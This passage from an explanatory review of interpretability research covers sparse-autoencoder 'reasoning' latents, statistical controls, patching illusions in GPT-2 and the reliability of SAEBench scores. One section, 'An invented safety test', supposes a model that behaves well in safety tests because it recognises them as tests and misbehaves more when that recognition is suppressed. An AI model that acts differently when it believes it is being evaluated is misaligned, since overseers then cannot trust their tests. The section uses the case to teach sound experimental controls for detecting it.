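|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 0% |
| Reasoning | Ordinary | 0% |
| Original | Reasoning | 4% |
| Reasoning | Reasoning | 51% or 60%, depending on which changed first |

This is some evidence for the "learned" reading, since reasoning text alone did not produce the latents. But the 46 latents came from an autoencoder trained on the reasoning model with reasoning text, so the closest matches should appear in the last row regardless of what the latents represent. To show that the pattern is specific to reasoning, the researchers would also need to trace other latents from the same autoencoder. When they made such a comparison between layers, 39.5% of the 200 candidates had a close match in layer 15, compared with 24% of random latents.

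### Selection by contrast

In many studies of reasoning, researchers run two collections of text through a model, one with reasoning and one without, and keep the latents whose activity differs most between them. *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), for instance, reported that steering such features raised one reasoning model's accuracy by 3.34% and 4.80% on two sets of maths questions. ReasonScore is similar, but it compares tokens near the ten words with other tokens in the same collection.

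Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that reasoning text differs from other text in vocabulary and style as well as reasoning. Comparing a latent's activity on the two kinds of text can't separate these differences. The researchers rank latents by Cohen's $d$, the difference between a latent's average activity on the two kinds of text divided by the typical spread within them. Suppose a latent has the value 1 on any text containing "wait" and 0 on all others, and that "wait" occurs in 60% of the reasoning texts and 2% of the rest. The averages are 0.60 and 0.02, the spread is about 0.36, and $d$ is 1.6. By the usual conventions, 0.8 is a large effect, so this word detector would rank near the top.

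Ma and colleagues also argue that sparsity makes such detectors more likely. In their simplified model, an activation during reasoning has two parts. One is a cue, such as the presence of "wait", with constant strength $a$ along a single direction. The other has overall strength $b$ and is spread at random over many directions, varying with how the model words and organises its reasoning. They assume that the autoencoder has exactly these directions, all at right angles to one another. The sparsity penalty then reduces the magnitude of the activation's value along each direction by $\lambda/2$, or to zero if it was smaller than that.

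Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1, the varying part covers 100 directions, and $\lambda$ is 0.4. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8. The varying part has a typical value of 0.1 along each of its directions, and anything below 0.2 disappears. The autoencoder therefore keeps 64% of the cue's squared strength and about 1% of the varying part's, although the two started equally strong.

The result depends on the assumption that reasoning has no steady direction of its own. If it had one, the autoencoder would keep it as easily as it keeps the cue. Ma and colleagues present the model as motivation for their experiments, not as a description of how autoencoders train.

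### Inserting words into text without reasoning

Ma and colleagues require a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria:

- **Specificity:** it is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
- **No spurious correlation:** it isn't active on text without reasoning that merely contains phrases such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
- **Invariance:** it stays active when somebody rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

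They took 1,000 texts from each of two reasoning collections and 1,000 ordinary texts, mostly from the web, and cut each text to 64 tokens. For each model and layer, they selected the 100 latents with the highest $d$, which addresses the first criterion. In the main experiments, the average $d$ for these groups of latents was between 0.68 and 1.04.

To test the second criterion, the researchers found the tokens that activated each latent most strongly. They put three of these tokens at the start of the ordinary texts, scattered them throughout or substituted them for other words. They also inserted short phrases, and tokens together with the words that usually precede them. They classified each latent by the largest effect any of these methods had on its activity.

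| Model and reasoning texts | Large effect ($d$ ≥ 0.8) | Medium (0.5–0.8) | Small (0.2–0.5) | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22, maths | 63 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22, maths | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, maths | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, general questions | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
| Gemma 2 2B, general questions | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

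According to the abstract, between 45% and 90% of the candidates activate after the researchers insert a few tokens. This range includes small effects. With a $d$ of 0.2, a text with added tokens would activate the latent more than an unaltered text about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Large effects, for which that figure is at least 71%, occurred in 23% to 66% of the candidates in the main experiments. In the two Gemma 2 models, covered in an appendix, at most 8% of candidates showed large effects, and in two of the runs on these models only 43% showed any effect.

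The tokens explain many of the candidates in the newer Gemma models and in DeepSeek's, but few in Gemma 2. A large effect shows that a latent's activity on its own is poor evidence of reasoning, but the latent could still respond to reasoning as well as words.

### The search for counterexamples

Latents that the tokens barely affected could still depend on style or on longer patterns. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 such latents from each run and had Gemini 3 Pro try to refute the idea that they represent reasoning. Gemini received a latent's strongest tokens and some reasoning texts that activated it, and proposed what the latent might be detecting. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

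- Text without reasoning that contains the suspected pattern. This counted if the latent's activity exceeded half its maximum on the original reasoning texts.
- A paraphrase of a reasoning text that keeps the meaning. This counted if the latent's activity stayed below 5% of that maximum.

Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop once it had three of each. It then gave a verdict based on all the evidence. It classified none of the 248 latents in the main experiments as a genuine reasoning feature, with high confidence in 236 cases. The 117 latents from three other models also failed. Many activated on openings such as "Let's break down" and "I need to figure out", or on the formal style of "We are given" and "The problem asks".

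How much the result of 0 out of 248 shows depends on how often a good latent would survive the search. The experiment tested only candidate reasoning latents. Running the same search on latents with uncontroversial labels, such as one for DNA sequences, would show whether Gemini can find a few counterexamples to almost any label. It may sometimes be able to, since Tian and colleagues found that even latents with excellent label scores can fail to activate on text that should activate them. Gemini also judged whether its own search had succeeded, although the activity thresholds were fixed.

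### Whether the original latents failed

Ma and colleagues tested Galichin and colleagues' autoencoder on the same model and layer, but did not specifically test their 46 latents. They chose 100 candidates from the same 65,536 latents, using Cohen's $d$ on different texts instead of ReasonScore. Some of the 46 may be among these candidates, but the main results do not identify them.

Of this autoencoder's 100 candidates for maths, 77 reacted at least slightly to inserted tokens, as did 59 of its 100 candidates for general questions. Gemini examined 40 of the remaining latents, and all of them failed. The 46 are more likely than these candidates to depend on particular words, because ReasonScore rewards activity near ten such words. Many of the 46 would therefore probably fail too, but nobody has shown this for any particular latent.

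Some of the disagreement is about what the latents are supposed to represent. A latent that responds to many ways of expressing doubt could fairly be labeled "expressions of uncertainty", which is close to the label Galichin and colleagues chose. Inserting "maybe" into ordinary text would then be a legitimate way to activate it. The tests are evidence against the researchers' stronger claim, that the latents are responsible for the model's reasoning mechanisms. The steering results alone don't establish that claim, because amplifying a detector for "wait" could make a model write "wait" and then recheck its work.

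Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents that researchers choose by activity. They don't rule out latents that mix words with reasoning, or reasoning spread over many latents.

Five of the seven researchers behind the original paper later worked on Korznikov and colleagues' study of partly random autoencoders. That study cites the original paper only as an example of what interpretability might help people understand, and it was not a reply to Ma and colleagues. Other researchers still rely on the original claim. In May 2026, four months after Ma and colleagues' paper appeared, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* described ReasonScore's results as "direct evidence that sparse features can expose internal reasoning mechanisms".

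### Chance findings among thousands of latents

Searching a large dictionary also produces false positives, even if the two collections of text differ only in reasoning. Suppose a researcher tests 65,000 latents at the 1% level, meaning that an unrelated latent has a 1% chance of passing. Even if none of them is related to reasoning, about 650 will pass. The researcher can then read the strongest examples for each, discard the latents whose examples are confusing, and publish the rest.

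Even if 300 of the latents are related to the target and all of them pass, about 647 unrelated ones also pass, so roughly two-thirds of the apparent discoveries are false.

One solution is to divide the 1% threshold by 65,000, which keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 1% but will miss weaker effects. Another is to repeat the test on new texts, which only six or seven of the 650 false positives would pass.

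Chance does not explain the reasoning candidates, however. With 1,000 texts on each side, the largest $d$ among 65,536 unrelated latents would be only about 0.2, far below the averages that Ma and colleagues report. With 20 texts on each side, it would be well above 1. Their candidates do distinguish the two collections, but they may be responding to particular words rather than to reasoning. A latent that detects the word "wait" would also pass a stricter threshold, and it would pass again if the test were repeated on new reasoning texts.

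### Knockoffs

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) proposes using knockoffs, a statistical method, to control chance findings. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent's activity that has the same correlations with the other latents. The researcher generates it without looking at the texts' labels, so it can't contain any additional information about those labels.

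The method trains a simple classifier to predict the labels from the real latents and their knockoffs together. Each latent then gets a score $W$, which is the size of the classifier's weight for the real latent minus the size of its weight for the knockoff. An unrelated latent is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so its score is equally likely to be negative or positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. The researcher chooses the lowest threshold $t$ for which

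$$\frac{1 + \text{number of latents with } W \le -t}{\text{number of latents with } W \ge t} \le 0.1$$

For example, if 40 latents score above 0.3 and three score below −0.3, the ratio is (3 + 1)/40, or 10%, and 0.3 is an acceptable threshold. On average over repeated experiments, at most 10% of the selected latents should then be false discoveries.

Enkhbayar applied this method to an autoencoder with 32,768 latents for Pythia 70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative. The method needs more texts than latents, so he tested only the 512 most active. It selected 129 of them.

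The paper concludes that about 25% of the 512 latents carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% do not. The claim about the other 75% does not follow, because the method limits the number of false discoveries but not the number of real ones it misses. That limit also depends on the researcher knowing how the latents' activity is distributed. Enkhbayar used a bell curve, which is a poor fit for values that are never negative and often zero.

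Even with a perfect guarantee, the method tests only whether a latent is associated with a label. Enkhbayar acknowledges that it doesn't explain what the selected latents represent or show that they affect the model's output. If a researcher used it on texts labelled "reasoning" and "not reasoning", a latent for "wait" would count as a true discovery, because the word helps to predict the label. A latent that tracked reasoning itself might not even be selected if the latents for words already predicted the label so well that it added little.

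## What changing a feature can show about its meaning

Knockoffs select latents, but researchers need interventions to find out whether a network uses them. The conclusions they can draw depend on how they change the activation and what they compare the result with.

### Removing, replacing and amplifying

Researchers usually remove a latent by setting it to zero and subtracting its contribution from the activation. If the network then does worse on some inputs, they call the latent necessary for those inputs.

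Activation patching means replacing an activation with one from another input, as Huang and colleagues did with prompts about years. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of copying an activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" (the source) into a run on "The Colosseum is in" (the base). If the model then answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", researchers call the activation sufficient, meaning that copying it was enough to change the answer.

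Amplifying a latent means setting it to a high value, as Templeton and colleagues did with the Golden Gate Bridge latent. This shows that pushing the network in the latent's direction has an effect, but not that the network depends on the latent or that the latent matters at its usual strength.

A signal can be sufficient for an output without being necessary, or the reverse. Suppose a filter marks a message as spam if it contains a suspicious link or comes from an unknown sender. When both signals are present, removing either one changes nothing, although each is sufficient. If the filter requires both, removing either one clears the message, but adding one to a message that has neither has no effect. Makelov and colleagues mention a similar complication in language models, where normally inactive backup components can take over when a researcher removes another component. So if removing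 a signal has no effect, that is weak evidence that the network ignores it.

Removing a neuron's activation can also cause damage that has little to do with what the neuron represents. If the activation normally stays close to 5, setting it to 0 gives later layers an input outside the range they normally receive. Replacing the activation with its average, or with its value on another text, is a milder test.

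An intervention's effect should also be specific, meaning limited to the behaviour that the label names. If removing a "capital cities" latent makes a model worse at capitals, arithmetic and grammar, the experiment has shown only that the model performs worse without it. Templeton and colleagues measured a different kind of "specificity", which concerns a latent's inputs.

### Effects that fit several labels

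Even a specific effect doesn't confirm a label, because several labels can predict the same result.

Suppose amplifying a latent labelled "medical emergencies" makes a model tell people to call an ambulance. The latent might represent medical emergencies, urgency of any kind, or just the word "ambulance". Amplifying it on a prompt about a burst water pipe helps separate these possibilities. If the latent represents urgency, the model should tell the person to call a plumber at once, and if it represents the word "ambulance", the model may recommend an ambulance for the pipe. More prompts about chest pain would not help, because we would expect the same answer under all three interpretations.

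According to Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, researchers who use patching to identify a mechanism assume that they have covered every pathway that matters, that the patch doesn't switch on a normally inactive pathway, and that their measure of the output captures the behaviour they care about. Papers rarely state these assumptions. Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can switch on an inactive pathway while producing exactly the output the researcher hoped for.

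### A patch that creates its own effect

Their argument concerns patches along a single direction, which leave the rest of the activation alone. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the patched activation is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v$$

Here $v \cdot h$ is the strength of the activation $h$ along $v$.

Suppose a layer has two numbers. The first is −1 for the base input and 1 for the source input. The second is always 0. The rest of the network returns the second number as the output, so the output is 0 for both inputs and the difference in the first number has no effect on it.

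A researcher now patches along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The base activation (−1, 0) has a strength of −0.71 along $v$, and the source activation (1, 0) has a strength of 0.71. The patch adds the difference, 1.41, times $v$, which is (1, 1). The result is (0, 1), which changes the output from 0 to 1.

| What the researcher copies from the source | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The first number | (1, 0) | 0 |
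| The second number | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The component along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, 1) | 1 |
| The component along $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, −1) | −1 |

A patch works only if the value along the patched direction differs between the two inputs and can influence the output. In this example, the first number differs between the inputs but is disconnected from the output, while the second could influence the output but is dormant, because no input ever changes it. The diagonal direction mixes the two, so patching along it uses the difference in the disconnected number to change the dormant one.

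Setting the component along $v$ to zero doesn't expose the problem. It turns (−1, 0) into (−0.5, 0.5) and moves the output to 0.5, so by this test the direction looks necessary as well as sufficient.

A researcher is unlikely to pick such a direction by accident, but training can find one. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired output. Makelov and colleagues prove that, when only a disconnected and a dormant direction are available, an equal mixture of the two is the best choice.

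### Names and facts in GPT-2

To look for this in a real model, Makelov and colleagues used sentences such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, write a signal in layers 7 and 8 that indicates whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers read this signal and copy the name that appears only once. The neurons in layer 8 sit between these two groups of heads, but the earlier researchers had found no significant contribution from them.

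Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction among these neurons and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They patched each direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders and measured how far this reduced the gap between GPT-2's scores for the correct and wrong names. A fall of 100% means the two names score equally on average, and a larger fall means the wrong name scores higher.

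| What they patched | Fall in preference | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction among these neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

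The disconnected part is easy to find for the neurons. A table of weights turns their 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on later layers. The residual stream has no such clean division, so there the researchers counted as connected only what can affect the heads known to copy the name. As in the two-number example, the learned neuron direction lost most of its effect without the disconnected part, and copying all the neurons slightly strengthened the correct answer.

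The test sentences had different names, objects and wording from the training sentences, so DAS hadn't just memorised its examples. The most telling result came from a control in which the researchers replaced this layer's weights with random numbers. They could still find a direction among its activations, and its effect was even stronger, so evidently even a layer that has learned nothing can contain a direction that seems to carry the signal.

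By contrast, the residual-stream direction kept most of its effect. Its cosine similarity with the direction to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Makelov and colleagues therefore still recommend DAS, but at bottlenecks such as the residual stream, where a signal cannot bypass the patched activation, and with added checks that go beyond the final output.

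Makelov and colleagues found the same problem with facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but this stopped working without the disconnected part, and patching all the neurons in the layer did almost nothing. This may explain the older puzzle of why ROME, a method that edits a fact by slightly changing one layer's weights, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. In layers 20 to 35, they could closely imitate ROME's edits with an intervention along one direction, and that intervention also failed without the disconnected part, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where a model stores a fact.

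These results could also mean that the neurons contain two real signals that normally cancel, like the last two rows of the two-number table, and that patching one direction separates them. Makelov and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, but they think it unlikely because the directions appear even with random weights. Their argument also applies to almost any layer of neurons between two parts of the model that communicate, and it would be surprising if all these layers took part in the task.

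### Whether such effects are illusions

Several of the researchers behind DAS object to calling these effects illusions (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024, *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*). They argue that a network's activations vary in many directions that later layers ignore, so a sound direction will often have a disconnected part. They would regard a real case of the effect, if one were established, as interesting evidence of hidden causal structure.

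Wu and colleagues argue that removing the disconnected part can make a sound direction look bad, and they illustrate this with a toy network from the original paper. For an input $x$, the network's hidden activation is $(x, 0, x)$. Its output is twice the second number plus the third, which equals $x$. The third number carries the signal, so (0, 0, 1) is a sound direction. Removing its disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base of 1 and a source of 5, patching along the full direction gives 5. They calculate that patching along the remaining part gives only 1.8, a fifth of the intended change.

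This calculation is flawed because the remaining direction has a length of 0.45, while the patching formula requires a length of 1. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would strengthen their case, but the rescaled direction, roughly (0, 0.89, 0.45), moves the output all the way to 5, so the sound direction passes the test. The direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory in this network, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also passes. The output depends on only one direction, so removing the disconnected part of any candidate leaves the same line. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't define an illusion in general, though for a different reason from the one they give.

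Their other objections concern the experiments. The neuron direction changed only 4.2% of GPT-2's answers, compared with around 85% in their own work on the model Alpaca, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything. They also say that a percentage fall in preference can exaggerate the effect, since a drop in the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% counts as a fall of about 50%. That example is far from the actual task, in which GPT-2 favours the right name by about 33 to 1 on average. A 46.7% fall in preference reduces those odds to roughly 6.5 to 1, a considerable shift for one layer, even if the answer rarely changes.

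They have a stronger case against the experiment on facts. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The training may have only fitted the direction to produce the source's answer, and the direction would probably fail on other facts.

Part of the dispute is about whether to use the word "illusion". The patch in the two-number example correctly shows that the network would respond if its second number changed. But without the patch that number never changes, so it is wrong to conclude that the network uses this layer to tell the inputs apart, whatever the result is called.

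Later researchers have had to explain why the problem doesn't affect their own patches. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025), for example, points out that it chose its subspaces to be as independent of one another as possible, rather than for large effects, and that it patched the residual stream.

### Comparing a part with the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, make the disagreement measurable. They copy the entire activation at the same place and use the effect of doing so as the reference. Copying involves no training, so it transfers only what the network computed there.

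They prove that if researchers split an activation into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of patching the parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. In the two-number example, which is linear, the sum is exact. Patching the two diagonals has effects of 1 and −1, and patching the whole has an effect of 0. One part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts push the output in the opposite direction. So a larger effect doesn't show that a method has isolated a concept more cleanly, yet the usual training objective for DAS keeps rewarding larger effects.

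Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on fourteen models. Just before the output, copying the whole activation has exactly the same effect as swapping the input. For film reviews in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained in the usual way moved the answer about three times as far as swapping the input did. When they trained directions to match the effect of swapping the input, most of the excess disappeared across the models. At one word in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the usual training gave an effect 8.5 times as large as the network's own.

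A direction isn't necessarily wrong if it has a larger effect than the whole activation. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider sound also had a larger effect than the whole residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%). The comparison measures how much of a direction's effect the network produces by itself, and Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether the rest should be called an "illusion". Their experiments cover replacement, not amplification. Their addition rule may not hold for a sparse autoencoder, because its directions overlap, but researchers can still compare a latent's effect with that of the whole activation.

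### Activations the network never produces

No input gives the two-number layer the activation (0, 1), so the patch tests the network in a state it never enters. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this is common. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. Copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle even though each number occurs naturally on its own. Grant and colleagues found that DAS, sparse autoencoder reconstructions and patches that add the average difference between two classes also produce unnatural activations in real models. Amplifying a feature can move activations much further from natural ones, and they cite experiments that multiply a feature's value by up to 15.

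Such a departure is harmless to many claims if later layers ignore it, but it matters if it activates something that natural inputs don't activate. Grant and colleagues build a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B, and add the average difference between the classes to the B inputs. The network then classifies all of them as A, as intended, but for one input this happens only because the change activates a unit that is silent on every natural input of either class. In an extended version, the same change gives A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others. Grant and colleagues advise researchers to report how far an intervention departs from natural activations and to test it in several contexts.

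Software can partly automate the first check. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the models that score answers during training, measures how far a patched activation lies from the average of normal activations, relative to their spread. By default it flags distances above 2, but the right cut-off depends on the number of dimensions. For a bell-shaped distribution in 1,000 dimensions, an ordinary activation is about 32 from the average on this scale, so a cut-off of 2 would flag almost everything unless the software rescales the distance.

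### An invented safety test

The choice of comparison matters most when a developer wants to judge a model's safety. Suppose a developer suspects that a model behaves well in safety tests partly because it recognises them as tests. The model misbehaves in 10 of 500 test scenarios, and in 60 of them after the developer suppresses a latent labelled "this is a test".

Almost any large enough disturbance might make a model less careful, so the developer also needs to try random directions, moving the activation the same distance each time. This distance has to be measured in the activation itself, because setting two latents to five times their maximum can move it by very different amounts. If 50 random directions give between 5 and 20 cases of misbehaviour, 60 is clearly unusual, but if some of them also give 60, the result is little evidence that the effect has to do with tests.

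Having a larger effect than random directions is still a weak test. A random direction is nearly at right angles to any given direction that the network responds to, so many latents that the model uses for any purpose would pass. A stricter test compares the latent with others that are active on the same scenarios, such as ones for fiction or suspicious requests.

The label needs a separate test because the latent might represent caution in general. Suppressing it would then increase misbehaviour whether or not the model had recognised a test. To check this, the developer could suppress the latent in conversations that give the model no reason to suspect a test. If misbehaviour rises just as much there, "caution" is the better label, and the original experiment no longer supports the claim that recognising tests keeps the model well behaved.

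### The minimum controls

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, recommend testing for necessity and sufficiency, running the same method on baselines that should fail, and using several sets of prompts. For a claim that a network uses a latent in the way its label suggests, the experiments above call for at least these controls:

| Control | What it helps to rule out |
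|---|---|
| Equally large changes along random directions and other active latents | Any change of this size would have the same effect |
| Replacing the whole activation at the same place | The effect comes from a pathway that the network doesn't normally use |
| Removing the latent, or changing it within its natural range | The effect appears only at extreme values |
| Measuring unrelated behaviour | The intervention damages the model in general |
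| New prompts on which rival labels predict different outputs | The effect fits the label by coincidence |

A researcher who only wants to steer a model doesn't need some of these. If amplifying a latent reliably makes the model more polite and does no harm, it doesn't matter whether the model normally uses that latent to be polite. If removing a latent has no effect, a researcher should also remove other latents that carry similar information, both separately and together, before concluding that the model doesn't use it.

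## Benchmarks for sparse autoencoders and how reliable they are

Controls like these test a claim about one latent. Researchers who design autoencoders also need to compare whole dictionaries, and most have done so by reconstruction error at a given number of active latents. A useless dictionary can score well on this measure. With unlimited latents and only one active at a time, an autoencoder could store every activation as a separate direction and reconstruct them all perfectly without explaining any of them.

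In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) proposed a shared set of eight tests so that researchers would not have to rely on their own choice of examples and measures. One program runs all the tests on an autoencoder in one to two hours. The team also trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M. They used the same text in the same order for every autoencoder, which makes the designs easier to compare.

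### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench's metrics include the share of the loss that a reconstruction recovers and a label score, for which GPT-4o-mini labels 1,000 random latents and predicts which of 14 passages activate each one. Ten of the passages are random and four come from the latent's active examples, so a model that always answered "inactive" would be right about 71% of the time.

Sparse probing, which Korznikov and colleagues also used, consists of 35 yes-or-no tasks on concepts such as a text's language or a person's profession. For each task, researchers pick the latent whose average activity differs most between the "yes" texts and the "no" texts and train a classifier on that latent alone.

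RAVEL is the editing test from the same study. If it copies latents' values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", the cause score measures whether the model now places Paris in Japan, and the isolation score measures whether the model still gives French as the language of Paris. The editing score is the average of the two.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) begins with a deliberately biased classifier. Researchers train it to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it learns to rely partly on gender. They then remove the latents most closely tied to gender and test the classifier on a balanced set of people. The score is the share of the possible improvement that they achieve:

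$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

Each $A$ is an accuracy, and $A_{\text{best}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on profession without the bias. If removing ten latents raises accuracy from 60% to 67%, and $A_{\text{best}}$ is 95%, the score is 0.2.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate classifier for each of several professions. Researchers remove the latents that matter most to one classifier, such as the one for dentists. The score is the fall in that classifier's accuracy minus the average fall in the others, so a fall of 15 percentage points for dentists and an average of 3 for the other professions gives 0.12.

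The remaining tests measure absorption and unlearning. The absorption test looks for latents that fail to activate on some of the inputs they should detect. For example, a latent for words beginning with "s" might not activate on some of those words. The unlearning test checks whether suppressing latents can remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology without worsening its answers on other subjects, such as geography.

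| Test | Reading it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Label score | Predictive label | Whether the network uses the latent |
| Sparse probing | One concept | What else activates the latent |
| Editing (RAVEL) | Used; one concept | Whether the network produces such an effect by itself |
| SCR | One concept; useful, for someone who wants to remove a bias | Whether the network's own output depends on the latents |
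| TPP | One concept | Whether the network's own output depends on the latents |

SCR and TPP change an activation and pass it to a classifier that the researchers trained. The rest of the language model never runs on the changed activation, so a good score can't show that the model uses the latents. RAVEL runs the model, but training on 7,000 examples determines which latents to copy, so the concern about trained patches applies to it too.

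None of the eight tests retrains the autoencoder to see whether its latents recur. The suite also lacks a random control, but Karvonen and colleagues report one in an appendix, comparing autoencoders for trained and untrained versions of Pythia 1B. Those for the trained model did much better on sparse probing and SCR, slightly better on label scores, and worse on TPP. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing TPP scores between models, because classifiers start out less accurate on the untrained one. The small difference in label scores, which come from a detection test instead of fuzzing, further supports Heap and colleagues' conclusion about larger models.

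The best design depended on the test. In a Matryoshka autoencoder, the first part of the list of latents must also reconstruct the activation on its own, which encourages the autoencoder to keep general latents as well as specific ones. On Gemma, these autoencoders reconstructed activations somewhat less accurately than the designs that were best at reconstruction, but they did best on sparse probing, absorption, editing, SCR and TPP. Larger dictionaries had higher label scores and better reconstruction, but in most designs they did worse on absorption and SCR. Karvonen and colleagues did not combine the tests into a single score because any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

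### Running the same test five times

Karvonen and colleagues required every test to be reproducible. A fixed seed makes a second run give the same score, but the score might still change with a different sample of latents or texts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), a co-author of SAEBench, checked whether it does for the five tests in the table and for a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

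He ran each test five times, with different seeds, on one of Google DeepMind's public autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. The autoencoder stayed the same, so any difference between the scores came from the test. From the standard deviation $s$ of the five scores, he calculated how large a gap between two autoencoders must be, if researchers test each of them once, before it is unlikely to be noise:

$$\text{smallest reliable difference} = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

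The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores vary. The factor 2.78 sets the confidence level at 95% and allows for the error in estimating $s$ from only five runs.

| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Label score | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Original sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
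| Cause score alone | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.086 |

For TPP with 50 latents removed, a second autoencoder would have to score almost twice as high before a single comparison meant anything.

The editing score, which is the average of the cause and isolation scores, varied much less than either of them. The cause and isolation scores had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, while their average had a standard deviation of 0.001. It would have been about 0.013 if the two scores varied independently. Runs in which more edits succeeded must therefore have had more side effects, with the isolation score falling by almost as much as the cause score rose. If a paper reported only the cause score, this trade-off could look like an improvement.

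### Scores during training

A measure of quality should normally rise as an autoencoder trains. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka autoencoders on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them at intervals. Scores for labels, editing and both kinds of probing improved. SCR and TPP scores fell over training on all four autoencoders when he tested them by removing 50 or more latents. With ten removed, the usual setting, TPP rose slightly, but SCR still fell on both BatchTopK autoencoders.

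SCR and TPP scores could fall with longer training even if the tests are sound. Absorption lowers the loss, so longer training might make concepts harder to separate. Distinguishing this from a faulty test requires data with known features.

Chanin also compared four Matryoshka autoencoders that differed in only one setting, because papers on new designs often report changes this small. He trained each variant from three seeds and tested every run repeatedly during training. He then calculated how much of the variation in each score came from the variant, the seed and fluctuations within a run. The variant accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only 7 of 34 scores. If the scores were pure noise, the variant's share would exceed 20% less than once in a thousand times.

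Chanin classifies four of the seven as reconstruction measures. The other three are the editing score, the 113-dataset probing score with one latent, and the same probing score with five latents. Some of the 34 scores come from the same test at different settings, such as SCR with 2, 5 or 500 latents removed.

Nobody knows how much the four variants differ in quality. If they are equally good, a test's failure to separate them is not an error. But a researcher who trains two similar autoencoders once each has little reason to think that the one with the higher SCR or TPP score would score higher again if both were retrained.

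### Testing the tests on known features

To compare against known features, Chanin used SynthSAEBench, the artificial dataset on which Korznikov and colleagues had repeated their recovery test. He and Garriga-Alonso built it from 16,384 features, about two-thirds of which form trees, where a narrow feature can be active only when a broader one is. He trained 35 autoencoders with 4,096 latents each, paired each latent with a different true feature, and averaged the cosine similarity between their directions. A benchmark score that reflects quality should rank the autoencoders in roughly the same order as this average does.

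Sparse probing tracked the autoencoders' true quality fairly well. With 16 latents, its rank correlation with that quality was 0.49 for concepts that matched a single feature and above 0.8 for concepts that combined several. On the single features, however, nearly every autoencoder scored above 99% even though the average cosines ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so an autoencoder can get a near-perfect probing score with quite inaccurate directions.

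SCR's rank correlation with dictionary quality was 0.65 at its usual setting but −0.64 with 500 latents removed, so better dictionaries tended to score lower when that many were removed. Even at the usual setting, 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders outscored one that Chanin had built from the correct directions. When researchers remove many latents, a falling SCR score is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder is getting worse.

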